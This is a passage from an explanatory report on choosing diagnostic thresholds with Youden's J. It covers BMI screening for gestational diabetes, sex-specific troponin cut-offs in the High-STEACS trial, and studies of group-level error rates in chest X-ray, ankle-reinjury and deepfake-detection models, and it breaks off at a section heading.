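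*Screening and Prognostic Performance of Pre-Pregnancy BMI for Predicting Gestational Diabetes Mellitus* pools Asian studies of whether BMI before pregnancy predicts diabetes during pregnancy. The last two columns below are for a hypothetical group of 100 pregnant women, 15 of whom develop the condition.

| BMI cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
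| 23 | 47% | 71% | 0.18 | 8 | 25 |
| 24 | 31% | 84% | 0.15 | 10 | 14 |
| 25 | 31% | 80% | 0.11 | 10 | 17 |

J is largest at the Asian cut-off of 23, which catches about two more cases than a cut-off of 25 but gives about eight more false alarms. The rows are not strictly comparable, though. Raising a cut-off from 24 to 25 within one population cannot lower specificity, so the fall from 84% to 80% must reflect differences between the studies behind each row. The estimate at 25 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval for sensitivity from 11% to 61%. A cut-off of 23 still misses more than half of the cases, so BMI alone is a poor screening test for this condition whatever the cut-off.

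### Troponin and the healthy 1%

Damaged heart muscle releases troponin into the blood. Doctors use a raised level, together with symptoms and an electrocardiogram, to diagnose a heart attack (myocardial infarction). International guidelines put the cut-off at the 99th percentile of a healthy reference population. This rule fixes specificity among healthy people at 99% and does not use the troponin levels of heart attack patients, whereas J depends on the levels in both groups.

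Healthy men have higher troponin levels than healthy women. On the high-sensitivity test used in the Scottish trial, the 99th percentile is 34 ng/L for men, 16 ng/L for women and 26 ng/L for both sexes together. If 26 ng/L is the cut-off for everyone, more than 1% of healthy men and fewer than 1% of healthy women test positive. Levels also rise with age. For troponin T, a different form of the protein, *Gender Specificities of Cardiac Troponin Serum Levels* reports that more than 10% of men aged 65 to 74 without cardiovascular disease exceeded the 14 ng/L cut-off used for both sexes.

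Early studies disagreed about how much sex-specific cut-offs matter. In *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) studied 1,126 consecutive patients with suspected heart attacks, and two cardiologists independently judged each diagnosis. With sex-specific cut-offs on a high-sensitivity test, the share of women diagnosed with a heart attack rose from 11% to 22%, and the share of men from 19% to 21%. *Sex-Specific Cut-Offs for High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* reviews a study of 2,734 patients in which replacing the common troponin T cut-off with sex-specific ones changed the diagnosis of two women and one man.

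### The High-STEACS trial

*High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome* (Shah, Anand and colleagues, 2018) reports the main results of the Scottish trial, High-STEACS. Between 2013 and 2016, the trial enrolled 48,282 consecutive patients who came to emergency departments with a suspected heart attack or a related condition. Laboratories ran both an older troponin test and a high-sensitivity test on every patient's blood. For at least six months, doctors saw only the older test's results, with the same cut-off for women and men, either 40 or 50 ng/L depending on the hospital. Each hospital then switched, at an early or late date chosen at random, to the high-sensitivity test, with cut-offs of 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men.

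Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019) broke the results down by sex in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*. "Myocardial injury" means a troponin level above the cut-off, whatever the cause.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 22,562 | 25,720 |
| Myocardial injury, older test | 3,521 (16%) | 5,068 (20%) |
| Myocardial injury, new test and sex-specific cut-offs | 4,991 (22%) | 5,369 (21%) |
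| Reclassified as having myocardial injury | 1,470 | 301 |

The number of women identified with myocardial injury rose by 42% and the number of men by 6%. The separate cut-offs for women and men explain only part of these increases, because the hospitals changed the test at the same time. Of the 1,470 reclassified women, 569 had levels above 26 ng/L, so the new test would have detected them with a common cut-off. The other 901 had levels between 16 and 26 ng/L, and only the lower cut-off for women detected them.

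Two physicians reviewed the records of every patient above the new cut-offs, and a third settled disagreements. Among the reclassified patients on whom the panel could agree, 401 of 1,270 women and 114 of 282 men had a type 1 infarction, a heart attack in which a clot forms in a coronary artery. So for each extra woman with a type 1 infarction, the new cut-off flagged about two with something else, such as heart damage from another illness.

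These figures cannot be used to calculate sensitivity, specificity or J. The panel did not review patients below the new cut-offs, and the definition of a heart attack requires troponin above the cut-off. The test is therefore part of its own reference standard, and sensitivity would be 100% at any cut-off. Lee and colleagues add that doctors sent about half as many women as men for coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, so the panel may have overlooked type 1 infarctions in women.

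Later events are a better check because they do not depend on the cut-off. Within a year, 13% of reclassified women and 14% of reclassified men had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 2% of women and 3% of men below the cut-offs. Age explains some of the gap, since reclassified patients were 75 on average and patients below the cut-offs were 58. But women between 16 and 26 ng/L had a similar event rate to reclassified women above 26 (13.4% against 13.0%), which is good evidence that one cut-off for both sexes would miss women at high risk, though it does not prove that 16 is the best cut-off for women. Shah and colleagues ask whether cut-offs should be based on a percentile of healthy people or chosen for diagnostic accuracy.

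### Did patients do better?

Finding more patients at risk did not clearly help them in the first year. Among reclassified patients, 105 of 720 (15%) had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease while doctors were using the older test, compared with 131 of 1,051 (12%) after the switch. After adjustment for age, sex, hospital and time, the odds ratio was 1.10 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.61). The main reports found no clear change among all women (18% before and 17% after) or all men (18% and 15%) with myocardial injury.

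Doctors acted on the new results in only a minority of cases. Among reclassified patients, angiography rose from 4% to 11%, and the use of two antiplatelet drugs together rose from 5% to 12%. The typical hospital stay rose from 21 to 51 hours. Many of these patients were already taking heart drugs, and two thirds did not have the kind of heart attack that the standard treatments are for.

The new cut-offs made the shares of women and men who tested positive almost equal, but women received less treatment than men. After the switch, 15% of women with myocardial injury and 34% of men had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, and 16% of women and 26% of men started a statin. Among patients with a type 1 infarction, 35% of women and 57% of men had the procedure. TCTMD's *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury* quotes Hayes, an outside commentator,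 who argued that a better test needs a plan for lowering the risk it reveals.

Longer follow-up was more encouraging. Lee, Doudesis and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay*, found that within five years, 63% of reclassified patients seen before the switch had a heart attack or died of any cause, compared with 54% of those seen after it. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94). This analysis was observational and used a broader outcome than the original one. The unadjusted rate also fell among patients whose classification had not changed, from 57% to 51% among those the older test had already identified and from 21% to 19% among those below the cut-offs. A general improvement over time could explain part of the fall among reclassified patients, although their hazard ratio was similar (0.76) in the period when only some hospitals had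 switched.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the five-year benefit was clear in patients who had heart damage without a heart attack (hazard ratio 0.83) but uncertain in those with a type 1 infarction (0.92, interval 0.83 to 1.01). Longer hospital stays may have given doctors time to find other heart conditions, but the trial did not record those investigations. Swedish data on 12,489 patients, reviewed in *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin*, fit the more cautious reading. Sex-specific cut-offs increased heart attack diagnoses by 11.5% in women and 9.8% in men, with no clear change in cardiovascular outcomes (hazard ratio 0.91, interval 0.80 to 1.03).

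### Guidance and the missing comparison

The Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction, which four heart organisations published in August 2026, uses sex-specific 99th percentiles to define myocardial injury (Nedungadi, 2026, *Top Things to Know*). Nicholas Mills, a High-STEACS investigator, was one of its three chairs. The task force argues that uniform cut-offs systematically under-recognise injury in women (HCPLive, 2026). That claim is partly true by definition, since the task force counts a woman as injured when she exceeds the female limit. The one-year results for women with troponin between 16 and 26 ng/L are stronger evidence for sex-specific cut-offs.

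The same cut-off for both sexes may still be adequate for ruling out a heart attack. MIMS's *Uniform threshold to rule out MI works well in male, female patients* (2024) reports a study in which a cut-off of 5 ng/L, far below the 99th percentile for either sex, was safe and effective in women and men.

In High-STEACS, no group of patients had doctors who used the new test with a common cut-off. The trial's cut-offs also fell for both sexes, from 40 or 50 for everybody to 16 for women and 34 for men. It therefore could not show what happens to men with levels between 26 and 34, who would test positive with a common cut-off and negative with the male one. Two other trials address these gaps. CODE-MI compares a lower cut-off for women with the common one, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hs-cTn* lists it as active but no longer recruiting. The DANSPOT trial covers all 22 hospital laboratories in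 Denmark, which switch to sex-specific limits at one-month intervals in random order. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A study of population and sex specific troponin cutoffs*, its researchers took the limits from the blood of healthy Danish donors and are following diagnosis, treatment and outcomes in men as well as women.

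## Experiments on AI models with one threshold for every group

Developers of medical AI models usually choose one threshold for all patients. To test the effect on each group, researchers train a model on public images, apply one threshold and count the errors in each group. Most of these experiments use chest X-rays, because several hospitals have released large collections that include patients' age and sex, and two American hospitals have also released patients' race. None of the main experiments chose the shared threshold by maximising J, but J for each group can be calculated from its error rates.

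### The underdiagnosis dispute

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on 707,626 images from three public collections. They studied one output, "no finding", which is positive when the model predicts no disease. A false positive is therefore a sick patient whom the model labels healthy. The researchers call the false positive rate the underdiagnosis rate because it is the share of sick patients the model misses.

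Each model used the single threshold that maximised F1. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, underdiagnosis rates were higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. They were often even higher for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In a collection from a government research hospital, the rates were highest for men and patients over 80, but its test set had very few patients that old.

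The groups that the models wrongly cleared most often were generally the ones they wrongly flagged least often. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, since a model that was merely noisier for some groups would make more errors of both kinds for them. The pattern is evidence against noise, but it would also appear if one group's scores were shifted towards "healthy" for any reason, as with groups A and B.

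Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) that a single threshold will produce unequal error rates whenever groups differ in age or in how common disease is. In CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford Hospital, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had the label "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. Developers can correct for such differences by resampling the data or adjusting thresholds, because the same image still means the same thing in every group.

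Wrong labels are harder to deal with. Suppose 100 patients in one group have a disease and their doctors overlooked it in 20 of them. An accurate model would flag all 100, but 20 of those flags would count as errors when checked against the doctors' records. A model that had learned to repeat the doctors' oversights would flag 80 and appear perfect. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test images, so any oversights of this kind were in both. The labels also came from software that read radiologists' reports, and its F1 for "no finding" in CheXpert was only 0.76 when checked against radiologists.

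Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the experiment cannot settle whether the models are fair. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu made a related objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even if disease is rarer in one group, because patients whom a triage system wrongly clears wait longer for care. That is a fair point about the harm. The cause of unequal rates still matters for the remedy, since a new threshold can correct a shift in scores but not wrong labels.

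### Equal J, different errors

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* and reported J for each group. They set each threshold so that the false positive rate was 20% across all patients. The table gives their results for MIMIC-CXR. Pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs.

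| Output | Group | AUC | Sensitivity | False positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | White | 0.85 | 75% | 19% | 0.55 |
| No finding | Asian | 0.86 | 74% | 17% | 0.58 |
| No finding | Black | 0.85 | 80% | 25% | 0.55 |
| Pleural effusion | White | 0.89 | 84% | 22% | 0.63 |
| Pleural effusion | Asian | 0.90 | 84% | 20% | 0.64 |
| Pleural effusion | Black | 0.91 | 79% | 15% | 0.64 |

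J and the AUC are almost the same for Black and White patients on both outputs. Yet the model wrongly labelled 25% of abnormal images from Black patients as healthy, compared with 19% from White patients. It also missed 21% of effusions in Black patients and 16% in White patients, and raised fewer false alarms for Black patients. On both outputs, Black patients' scores were shifted towards "healthy". As with groups A and B, comparing J alone would not reveal this shift.

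To find out why, the researchers resampled the test images so that the racial groups matched in size, age and prevalence. Most of the gap in false positive rates for "no finding" then disappeared, with rates of 21% for Black patients and 20% for White patients. Matching on age probably caused most of this change, since prevalence alone does not change a false positive rate. Black patients in MIMIC-CXR were two to five years younger on average than the others.

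The effusion gap remained after resampling, at 16% against 22%. In CheXpert, Black patients also had a lower AUC for effusion than White patients (0.85 against 0.87) and a lower J (0.54 against 0.57), so the model's weaker ranking of Black patients may explain part of the gap. Glocker and colleagues also tested each hospital's images with the model trained on the other hospital's. The gaps hardly changed, which suggests that they came mostly from the patients in the test set rather than from biases learned in training.

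### 117 models in two hospitals

Glocker and colleagues' main results came from one type of network and two outputs. In 2026, Lotfinia and colleagues tested more widely whether models can rank patients similarly well across groups but have different error rates. They used 702,206 images from ten public collections and 13 image encoders, which are neural networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They fitted a simple classifier to those numbers for each encoder and each disease. This gave 133 models, 117 for chest X-rays (nine encoders times 13 findings) and 16 for skin and retinal images.

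The researchers set one threshold for each model so that the model caught 80% of positive images in a validation set. They then measured the gap between the highest and lowest racial groups in AUC, sensitivity and false positive rate. To estimate how large these gaps would be by chance alone, they drew 1,000 new samples of patients, including all of each patient's images.

With all hospitals combined, the racial gap in false positive rate was statistically significant in all 117 models, and the gap in AUC was significant in 40. A model for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) raised false alarms on 34 of every 100 images from Asian patients and 11 of every 100 from Hispanic patients. But all of the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and about three quarters of the Asian ones from Stanford, so some of these gaps could come from differences between hospitals. The next table gives the results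 for each hospital separately.

| Measure | Hospital | Median racial gap | Gap expected by chance | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Boston | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0 of 117 |
| AUC | Stanford | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0 of 117 |
| False positive rate | Boston | 0.118 | 0.038 | 107 of 117 |
| False positive rate | Stanford | 0.059 | 0.029 | 54 of 117 |

In the typical Boston model, the group with the most false alarms had 12 more per 100 images without the finding than the group with the fewest. In Stanford the difference was 6. In 88 models, a significant gap remained among patients of similar ages in the same hospital with the same X-ray view. Age therefore explains less here than it seemed to in Glocker and colleagues' resampling.

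The group with the lowest false positive rate often had the lowest sensitivity too, so a low false positive rate did not mean that a model served a group better. In Boston this happened in 60 of the 117 models, about twice the 29 expected by chance, and the group was most often Hispanic patients. The link was weaker at Stanford, where it happened in 48 models against an expected 39, and the group was most often Black patients. The same trade-off appeared between women and men. In 102 of the Boston models, the sex with the lower false positive rate also had the lower sensitivity.

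Among patients under 40 in Boston, the median sensitivity was 50% for Hispanic patients and 70% for White patients, and the median false positive rates were 13% and 28%. If the scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, both pairs of rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.78, with the White patients' scores roughly half a standard deviation higher. J is similar in the two groups, at 0.37 for Hispanic patients and 0.42 for White patients, even though the test misses 50 of every 100 cases in the first group and 30 in the second. This calculation is rough because the rates are medians across models for 13 different findings. Sensitivity in both groups was also well below the 80% that the threshold was meant to achieve.

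The direction of the shift depends on the disease. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a model for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) on the Stanford images at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Sensitivity was 60% for Black patients and 47% overall, while specificity was 89% for Black patients and 94% overall. The AUC was 0.86 in both cases. Black patients therefore had fewer misses and more false alarms, the reverse of the effusion result. Their J was also higher, at 0.49 against 0.41. The threshold was far too high to maximise J, but it was closer to the best threshold for Black patients because their scores were higher.

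### Changing the model

If a model's error rates differ because it has learned something about race, better training might remove the gap. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more encoders on the Boston X-rays to test this. They varied the training method, balanced the racial groups in the images, and deleted words about race, sex and age from the accompanying reports or added a sentence stating them. They also tried an untrained encoder with random weights.

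| Encoder | Models with a significant racial gap in false positive rate | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix of patients | 146 of 156 | 0.089 |
| Race-balanced images | 75 of 78 | 0.096 |
| Reports without demographic words | 25 of 26 | 0.092 |
| Reports naming race, sex and age | 26 of 26 | 0.102 |
| Random weights | 13 of 13 | 0.093 |

These gaps are averages across the two hospitals. None of the 299 extra models had a significant racial gap in AUC at either hospital. The random encoder is the most informative row, because its gap can't come from anything the encoder had learned. The gap could still come from the classifier on top, which the researchers fitted to the same unbalanced images every time.

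The experiment therefore shows that balancing the encoder's training data doesn't help, but it doesn't show whether balancing all of the training data would. The balanced set was also much smaller, with 27,880 images instead of 180,300. The training method mattered somewhat. Encoders that learned to match X-rays to their written reports had higher AUCs, and where the size of the racial gap differed significantly between methods, these encoders almost always had the smaller gap.

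*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a more general model, trained on both images and text, using MIMIC-CXR. Its false positive rate for "no finding" also differed between groups, by around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. As in the 2021 study, groups with more errors of one kind had fewer of the other.

Age is the main exception to the finding that groups differ in error rates but not in ranking. Within hospitals, Lotfinia and colleagues found significant age gaps in AUC in 64 of the 117 models and in false positive rate in 116. The models are worse at telling sick from healthy in some age bands, and changing the thresholds can't fix that. AUC also differed significantly between insurance groups in 59 models, but none of these gaps remained significant when the researchers compared patients of similar ages. The same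 comparison reduced the number of models with a significant insurance gap in false positive rate from 116 to 18. Patients over 60 accounted for 81% of the images from people on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, and only 28% of those from people on Medicaid.

AUC differed significantly between women and men in only one of five collections, the Spanish PadChest. Eight of its 54 models had such a gap, and seven of those were for cardiomegaly, with a higher AUC for women.

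Race, age and sex may also be the wrong groups to compare. Bissoto and colleagues had an algorithm sort the test images into 15 clusters, using the cardiomegaly model's predictions and the images' general appearance. Sensitivity ranged from 10%, in a cluster made up largely of men with a high body mass index, to 98%. Across groups defined by patient records and image type, it ranged only from 39% to 60%. However, the clustering method itself widens the range. An algorithm that sorts images partly by their predicted scores will put high scores together, and a cluster of high scores has high sensitivity and low specificity at any moderate threshold. The lowest AUC, 0.67, came from a cluster of this kind. The low sensitivity among heavy men is a more useful warning, because a hospital can identify those patients without the clustering algorithm.

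### Counting patients, not images

The Boston test set contains about four images per patient. Images of the same patient look alike, so a model that wrongly flags the first X-ray of someone in intensive care will probably flag the next ten. A statistical test that treats these as eleven independent errors is far too likely to show a difference between groups.

Lotfinia and colleagues measured the problem by shuffling the race labels among patients, so that the groups differed only by chance. A sound test at the 5% significance level should then report a difference about 5% of the time.

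| Measure | Test that counts images | Test that resamples patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 13.3% | 6.2% |
| Sensitivity | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| False positive rate | 52.0% | 5.2% |

When the test used image counts, about half of the comparisons of false positive rates showed a racial gap that did not exist. Chance gaps in this rate were typically 2.1 times as large as expected from the image counts. For this measure, the images therefore provided only as much information as less than a quarter as many independent images.

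This casts doubt on some earlier results. Bissoto and colleagues' tests counted each image as independent, so some of the smaller gaps they found could be due to chance. Lotfinia and colleagues also re-analysed nine published studies, covering X-rays, mammograms, CT scans, tissue slides, and images of skin and eyes. These studies reported only group results and sizes, so Lotfinia and colleagues estimated how much repeated images would increase the gaps expected by chance in chest X-rays. Of the eight racial gaps in error rates that Glocker and colleagues published, seven were significant when every image counted as independent, and four remained significant after the adjustment. The 12-point gap in underdiagnosis that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found between groups defined by race and sex easily remained significant.

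Across the nine studies, 36 of 49 gaps between groups in sensitivity or false positive rate were significant, compared with at most one of 34 gaps in AUC. Dermatologists judging skin images showed the same pattern. All four of their gaps in error rates between light and dark skin were significant, and neither of their two AUC gaps was.

### Equal ranking is not proven

Two AUC gaps in the skin study were not significant, but they suggest real differences in ranking that the study was too small to confirm. The dermatologists' AUC gap on the full set of images was 0.13, more than twice what chance would produce, but one of the two groups had only 48 malignant lesions. One AI model had an AUC gap of 0.15 but almost no gap in error rates, probably because it classified nearly every lesion as benign.

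The tests on chest X-rays had more data but could still miss moderate gaps. In the typical Boston model, an AUC gap had to exceed 0.082 to count as significant, even before the correction for testing many models. A real gap of 0.06 could easily have gone unnoticed. With bell-shaped scores of equal spread, a fall in AUC from 0.82 to 0.76 lowers the highest possible J from 0.48 to 0.38.

Lotfinia and colleagues checked how often their test would detect a real difference by adding random noise to the scores of the smallest racial group. The test detected a difference in 25% of cases when the noise produced a typical AUC gap of 0.042 between groups, and in 64% when the typical gap was 0.078. The agreement between 117 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them were tested on the same patients.

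Researchers can also estimate the false positive rate more precisely than the AUC, because most images lack any given finding, while the AUC and the sensitivity both depend on the few images that have it. No racial gap in sensitivity was significant in either hospital, even though the medians for young patients were 20 points apart. Part of the contrast between 107 models with significant results and none is therefore due to the difference in precision.

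The size of the gaps is better evidence than the number of significant results. In the Stanford data, the racial gap in AUC was almost exactly what chance would produce, while the gap in false positive rate was twice that expected by chance. In the Boston data, the two gaps were 1.3 and 3.1 times what chance would produce. There is good evidence that most of the racial difference in these models comes from where the threshold falls on each group's scores. The evidence that the models rank every group equally well is weaker, especially in Boston. The researchers sensibly conclude that developers should look at thresholds before retraining a model, but they did not test any method of changing thresholds.

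### A gap at one threshold

The gaps also depend on the shared threshold. In groups A and B, whose scores were half a point apart, raising the threshold from 0 to 2.5 shrinks the gap in false positive rate from 19 points to 2 and widens the gap in sensitivity from 2 points to 19. An auditor who looked only at false alarms would call the first threshold unfair and the second almost fair. When a test is only moderately accurate, Lotfinia and colleagues' rule of 80% sensitivity leads to a relatively low threshold, which tends to make the gap in false alarms larger than the gap in misses. A pooled J threshold would be higher for such a test and would divide the difference more evenly between false alarms and misses.

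Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, measured fairness in face recognition at different thresholds. The system gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches the threshold. As the threshold rose, the gap between groups in false matches approached zero and the gap in missed matches approached one, so the same system appeared fair by the first measure and unfair by the second.

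This result is in the direction theory predicts, but it doesn't measure demographic bias. The photographs had no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names. A gap of nearly one means that the system rejected almost every genuine match in one group and almost none in another. Such a gap is hard to explain between groups sorted by initial unless some had very few genuine pairs, and the study doesn't report the confidence intervals that would show this.

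### What the best possible model would do

Even a model that uses the data perfectly can have different error rates in different groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analyse an ideal model that reports the true risk for any given set of patient characteristics, as if it had learned from unlimited and representative data. They ask when its error rates at a shared threshold are guaranteed to be equal across groups.

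Whether one threshold gives every group the same sensitivity and false positive rate depends on how the groups differ. One group may have more of the characteristics that raise risk, such as old age, or the same characteristics may carry different risks in different groups. A disease may be more common in one group but look the same in everyone, or it may be equally common but look different. Of these cases, only the one where the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone guarantees equal sensitivity and false positive rates, and only if the model cannot tell which group a patient belongs to.

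That exception is unlikely to hold for chest X-rays, because neural networks can predict a patient's recorded race from the image. A model that can distinguish the groups will give a patient from the higher-prevalence group a higher risk for the same signs of disease. This is correct for estimating risk accurately, but it leads to unequal error rates, as in the earlier example with a shared 10% risk threshold. The AUC can differ between groups for a similar reason, so the age gaps in ranking don't by themselves prove that a better model is possible.

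Pfohl and colleagues propose a further check. If a model has a higher false positive rate in a group that is also younger, the researcher reweights the whole population to match that group's age distribution, recalculates the false positive rate and compares it with the group's own. If the two agree, the difference in age accounts for the gap. Lotfinia and colleagues' comparisons within age bands serve a similar purpose.

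The check can also hide a model's poor performance. If a model performs poorly on all young patients because it saw few of them in training, adjusting for age will make the gap disappear, even though more data on young patients would have reduced the errors. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. Their argument also assumes that the data represent the patients the model will serve and that the recorded outcomes are correct. If doctors overlooked findings, some of those outcomes would be wrong. To find out whether such oversights explain part of the underdiagnosis gap, researchers would need to relabel the X-rays using fresh readings or the patients' later diagnoses.

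## Experiments that give each group its own threshold

Several teams have measured the effects of giving each group its own threshold. Two of them chose each group's threshold with Youden's J, one to predict ankle injuries and the other to detect faked photographs of faces.

### Ankle reinjury in women and men

*Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury* compares one J threshold for everyone with separate thresholds for women and men. The study followed 96 physically active young adults with chronic ankle instability at an American university. Of these, 28 of the 49 men and 13 of the 47 women sprained the same ankle again within two years. The researchers trained their models on 14 measurements, including sex, the number of previous sprains and how far the ankle bends. They chose and tested the thresholds by five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times, and used the majority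 of each person's five results.

The main model was an elastic net, a regression that keeps its weights small to avoid overfitting. With the pooled J threshold, its sensitivity was 61.5% in women and 92.9% in men. It also wrongly flagged 24% of women without a reinjury and 62% of men without one, and this larger difference gives the equalized odds gap of 0.384. Separate J thresholds cut the gap to 0.164. They also reduced it from 0.242 to 0.135 for XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees, and slightly, from 0.234 to 0.203, for the similar LightGBM.

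These figures do not show who gained. The published rates for the elastic net and XGBoost are precise enough to work out the number of people they are based on.

| Model and threshold | Women's reinjuries missed (of 13) | Men's reinjuries missed (of 28) | Women's false alarms (of 34) | Men's false alarms (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net, pooled J | 5 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| Elastic net, separate J | 3 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
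| XGBoost, pooled J | 5 | 4 | 11 | 10 |
| XGBoost, separate J | 5 | 7 | 14 | 8 |

With separate thresholds, the elastic net caught two more of the women's reinjuries and six fewer of the men's. Total misses rose from 7 to 11, and total false alarms fell from 21 to 18. The men were better off only if a false alarm is more than 1.5 times as bad as a miss. That is hard to believe, because a false alarm leads to balance and flexibility exercises, while a miss may mean another sprain. With XGBoost, the gap in sensitivity between men and women shrank only because the model caught fewer of the men's reinjuries. It caught no more of the women's and gave three more women a false alarm.

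With separate thresholds, J for the whole sample fell from 0.45 to 0.40 in the elastic net, although the paper concludes that they reduced the disparity without sacrificing overall predictive performance. Performance was preserved as measured by the AUC within each sex, which no threshold can change. The men's own J also fell, from 0.31 to 0.29, although their new threshold was meant to maximise it. The researchers had to choose that threshold from about 39 men at a time, and it was not the best one for the other 10.

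Chance affects all of these results. Only 13 women had a reinjury, so classifying one of them differently changes the sensitivity for women by 7.7 percentage points. The reduced gap of 0.164 has a 95% interval of 0.044 to 0.431. It may be due entirely to chance, because samples of this size would produce an average gap of about 0.16 even if the model had exactly the same error rates in both sexes. The original gap of 0.384 is too large to dismiss in the same way.

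The original gap was also probably not a fault in the thresholds. Men's risk of reinjury was 57% and women's 28%, and sex was the strongest predictor in the elastic net, so the men's higher scores reflected, at least in part, a real difference in risk. On a calibrated risk scale, the separate J thresholds would be 57% for men and 28% for women, so a man with a 50% risk would get no extra help while a woman with a 30% risk would. Using those thresholds means counting a miss as 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm in women but only 0.75 times as bad in men, and nothing about ankle injuries justifies that difference. The elastic net was well calibrated in the sample as a whole, so its thresholds probably came close to this pattern.

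The researchers also divided the share of women the elastic net flagged by the share of men it flagged. Separate thresholds raised this ratio from 0.43 to 0.68, which the researchers regard as still short of a common benchmark of 0.80. But a perfect predictor would have flagged 28% of the women and 57% of the men, giving a ratio of 0.48. With separate thresholds, LightGBM reached a ratio of 1.00, so it flagged the same share of women as men, although men were twice as likely to be reinjured.

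### Deepfake detectors and six groups

Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *FYC*, tested four detectors of AI-generated faces on a far larger dataset of 329,309 images, divided into six groups by sex and skin tone (light, medium or dark). A case here is a fake, so a false alarm is a real photograph that the detector labels as fake. Xception and EfficientNet-B4 are standard neural networks, while DAG-FDD and PG-FDD come from training methods meant to make detectors fairer.

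The researchers first changed only the thresholds, giving each group its own J threshold. Separately, they retrained the detectors for a few hours to even out false alarms between groups. Each retraining step pushes the network's weights in the direction that makes the groups' scores for real photographs most unequal, then calculates a correction from there. Finally, they added group J thresholds to the retrained detectors. The table gives the equalized odds gap across the six groups in percentage points, with the reduction from the original in brackets.

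| Detector | Original | Group J thresholds only | Retrained, pooled J threshold | Retrained, group J thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 10.5 | 9.6 | 2.7 (74%) | 6.5 (38%) |
| DAG-FDD | 12.2 | 7.5 | 2.9 (76%) | 3.7 (70%) |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 17.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 (35%) | 8.8 (50%) |
| PG-FDD | 9.6 | 9.9 | 5.6 (41%) | 5.8 (40%) |

Setting each group's threshold by J, without retraining, narrowed the gap in three detectors and slightly widened it in PG-FDD, from 9.58 to 9.88. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.4 points in all four. False alarms also fell (from 13.0% to 7.4% of real photographs for Xception), so the detectors must have missed more fakes.

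The mix of images explains this trade-off. The published error rates imply that fewer than 30% of the test images were real, so maximising J treats a missed fake as less than half as bad as a false alarm. A website that worries about labelling real people's photographs as fake might want this weighting, but here it results from the make-up of the dataset rather than a deliberate choice.

These comparisons with the original detectors are not very exact, because the original figures come from another team's evaluation and the paper gives two different values for PG-FDD's original accuracy, 96.2% and 94.5%. The last two columns can be compared more reliably, since both show averages of three runs from the researchers' own tests.

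In that comparison, the gap grew in three of the four detectors when group J thresholds replaced the pooled one. The increase was trivial for PG-FDD and about as large as the variation between runs for DAG-FDD, but the gap more than doubled for Xception. It clearly shrank only for EfficientNet-B4. Ezeakunne and colleagues still present the group thresholds as a further gain, because they compare the final result with the original detector, not the retrained one. Their case is stronger on false alarms, since group thresholds lowered the false positive rate in five of the six groups in one run of Xception.

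Giving each group its own J threshold can widen the gap between groups, because each threshold maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity within its own group, regardless of the others. In group A from the earlier examples, non-cases average 0 and cases average 2. Group D is the same except that its cases have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. With equal numbers from each group, the pooled J threshold is 1.09. Specificity is then 86% in both groups, and sensitivity is 82% in A and 68% in D. The group J thresholds are 1.0 for A and 1.24 for D, which change the sensitivities to 84% and 65%. Because J is nearly flat around its peak, each group's J rises by less than 0.004, but the equalized odds gap grows from 0.14 to 0.19.

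Ezeakunne and colleagues chose J because it responds to each group's own trade-off between the two error rates, but they did not thoroughly test it against rules that aim at equal rates. They also set the thresholds on 50,000 training images that may have been used to train the original detectors. Detectors can score images they were trained on differently from new ones, so this may also have made some of the thresholds wrong.

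### Thresholds that aim at a small gap

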